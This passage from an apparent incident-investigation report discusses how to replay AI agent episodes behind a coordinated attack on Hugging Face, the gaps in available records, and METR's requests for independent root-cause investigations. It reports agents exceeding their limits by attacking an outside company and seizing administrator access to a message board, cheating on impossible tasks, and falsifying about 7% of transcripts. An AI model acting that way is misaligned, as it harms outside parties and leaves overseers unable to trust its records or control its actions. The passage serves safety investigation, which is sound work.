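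The other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that the investigators used for their analysis. Someone could in principle replay its episodes, but the result might not apply to HPIM.

#### What a replay would look like

A four-arm experiment would combine the two suspected causes.

| | Recorded message board | Empty message board |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The original situation | Tests whether the agent attacks outsiders by itself |
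| Solvable task | Tests whether the board draws in an agent that could finish its task | Baseline |

Because the task is part of the agent's first instructions, all four arms would have to start at the beginning of the episode. The agents would need a sealed environment with imitation servers, since a faithful replay could otherwise repeat the attack. The outcome to measure should be an attack on *any* outside company, because an agent without the board might never think of Hugging Face and might attack another company instead.

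The investigator should draw the agents at random from those that were on the board, because the few that coordinated the attack were unusual. Agents that declined to take part would also be worth replaying. Wijk and colleagues found one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

Joint necessity seems the most likely result for this particular attack. The impossible tasks gave many agents a reason to cheat, and the board gave hundreds of them a way in that only a few had discovered. But an agent with an impossible task and an empty board might still have done something comparably harmful, and the existing records aren't enough to determine whether it would have.

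The experiment would show how the board affected one agent at a time if the recorded messages were left in place. To find out whether the attack as a whole would have happened, the investigator would have to rerun a large group of agents together, so that their messages could change too.

#### Missing records and METR's requests

A replay would need access to HPIM and the whole-episode records described earlier, including the exact requests and snapshots of each agent's environment. It would also need the contents of the board at any given moment, since an agent in a new continuation may check it at a different time. The available records fall short of this in several ways:

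- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these with a median error of about 12 seconds in their test, but some estimates may be off by hours.
- Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had been reset.
- OpenAI copied the board on July 20. Agents had by then gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, so Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they changed or deleted messages.
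- Some agents also communicated in other places, which the copy doesn't cover.

Agents had also partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts examined, so an investigator would have to check a transcript against independent records before restoring an episode from it.

METR published a list of what investigators need in late July, after the attack and just before its own researchers started work at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it asked developers to let independent researchers do the following:

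- run all the models involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- use complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training

For more thorough investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes. Unlike replaying the model's episodes, this experiment could address why the model was inclined to join an attack.

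At OpenAI, the researchers received a large set of transcripts and spoke with nine staff members in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which a replay needs more than anything else on METR's list. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, but a developer can keep such a model out of ordinary use and still preserve a working copy, with its serving software, for investigators to run in a sealed environment.
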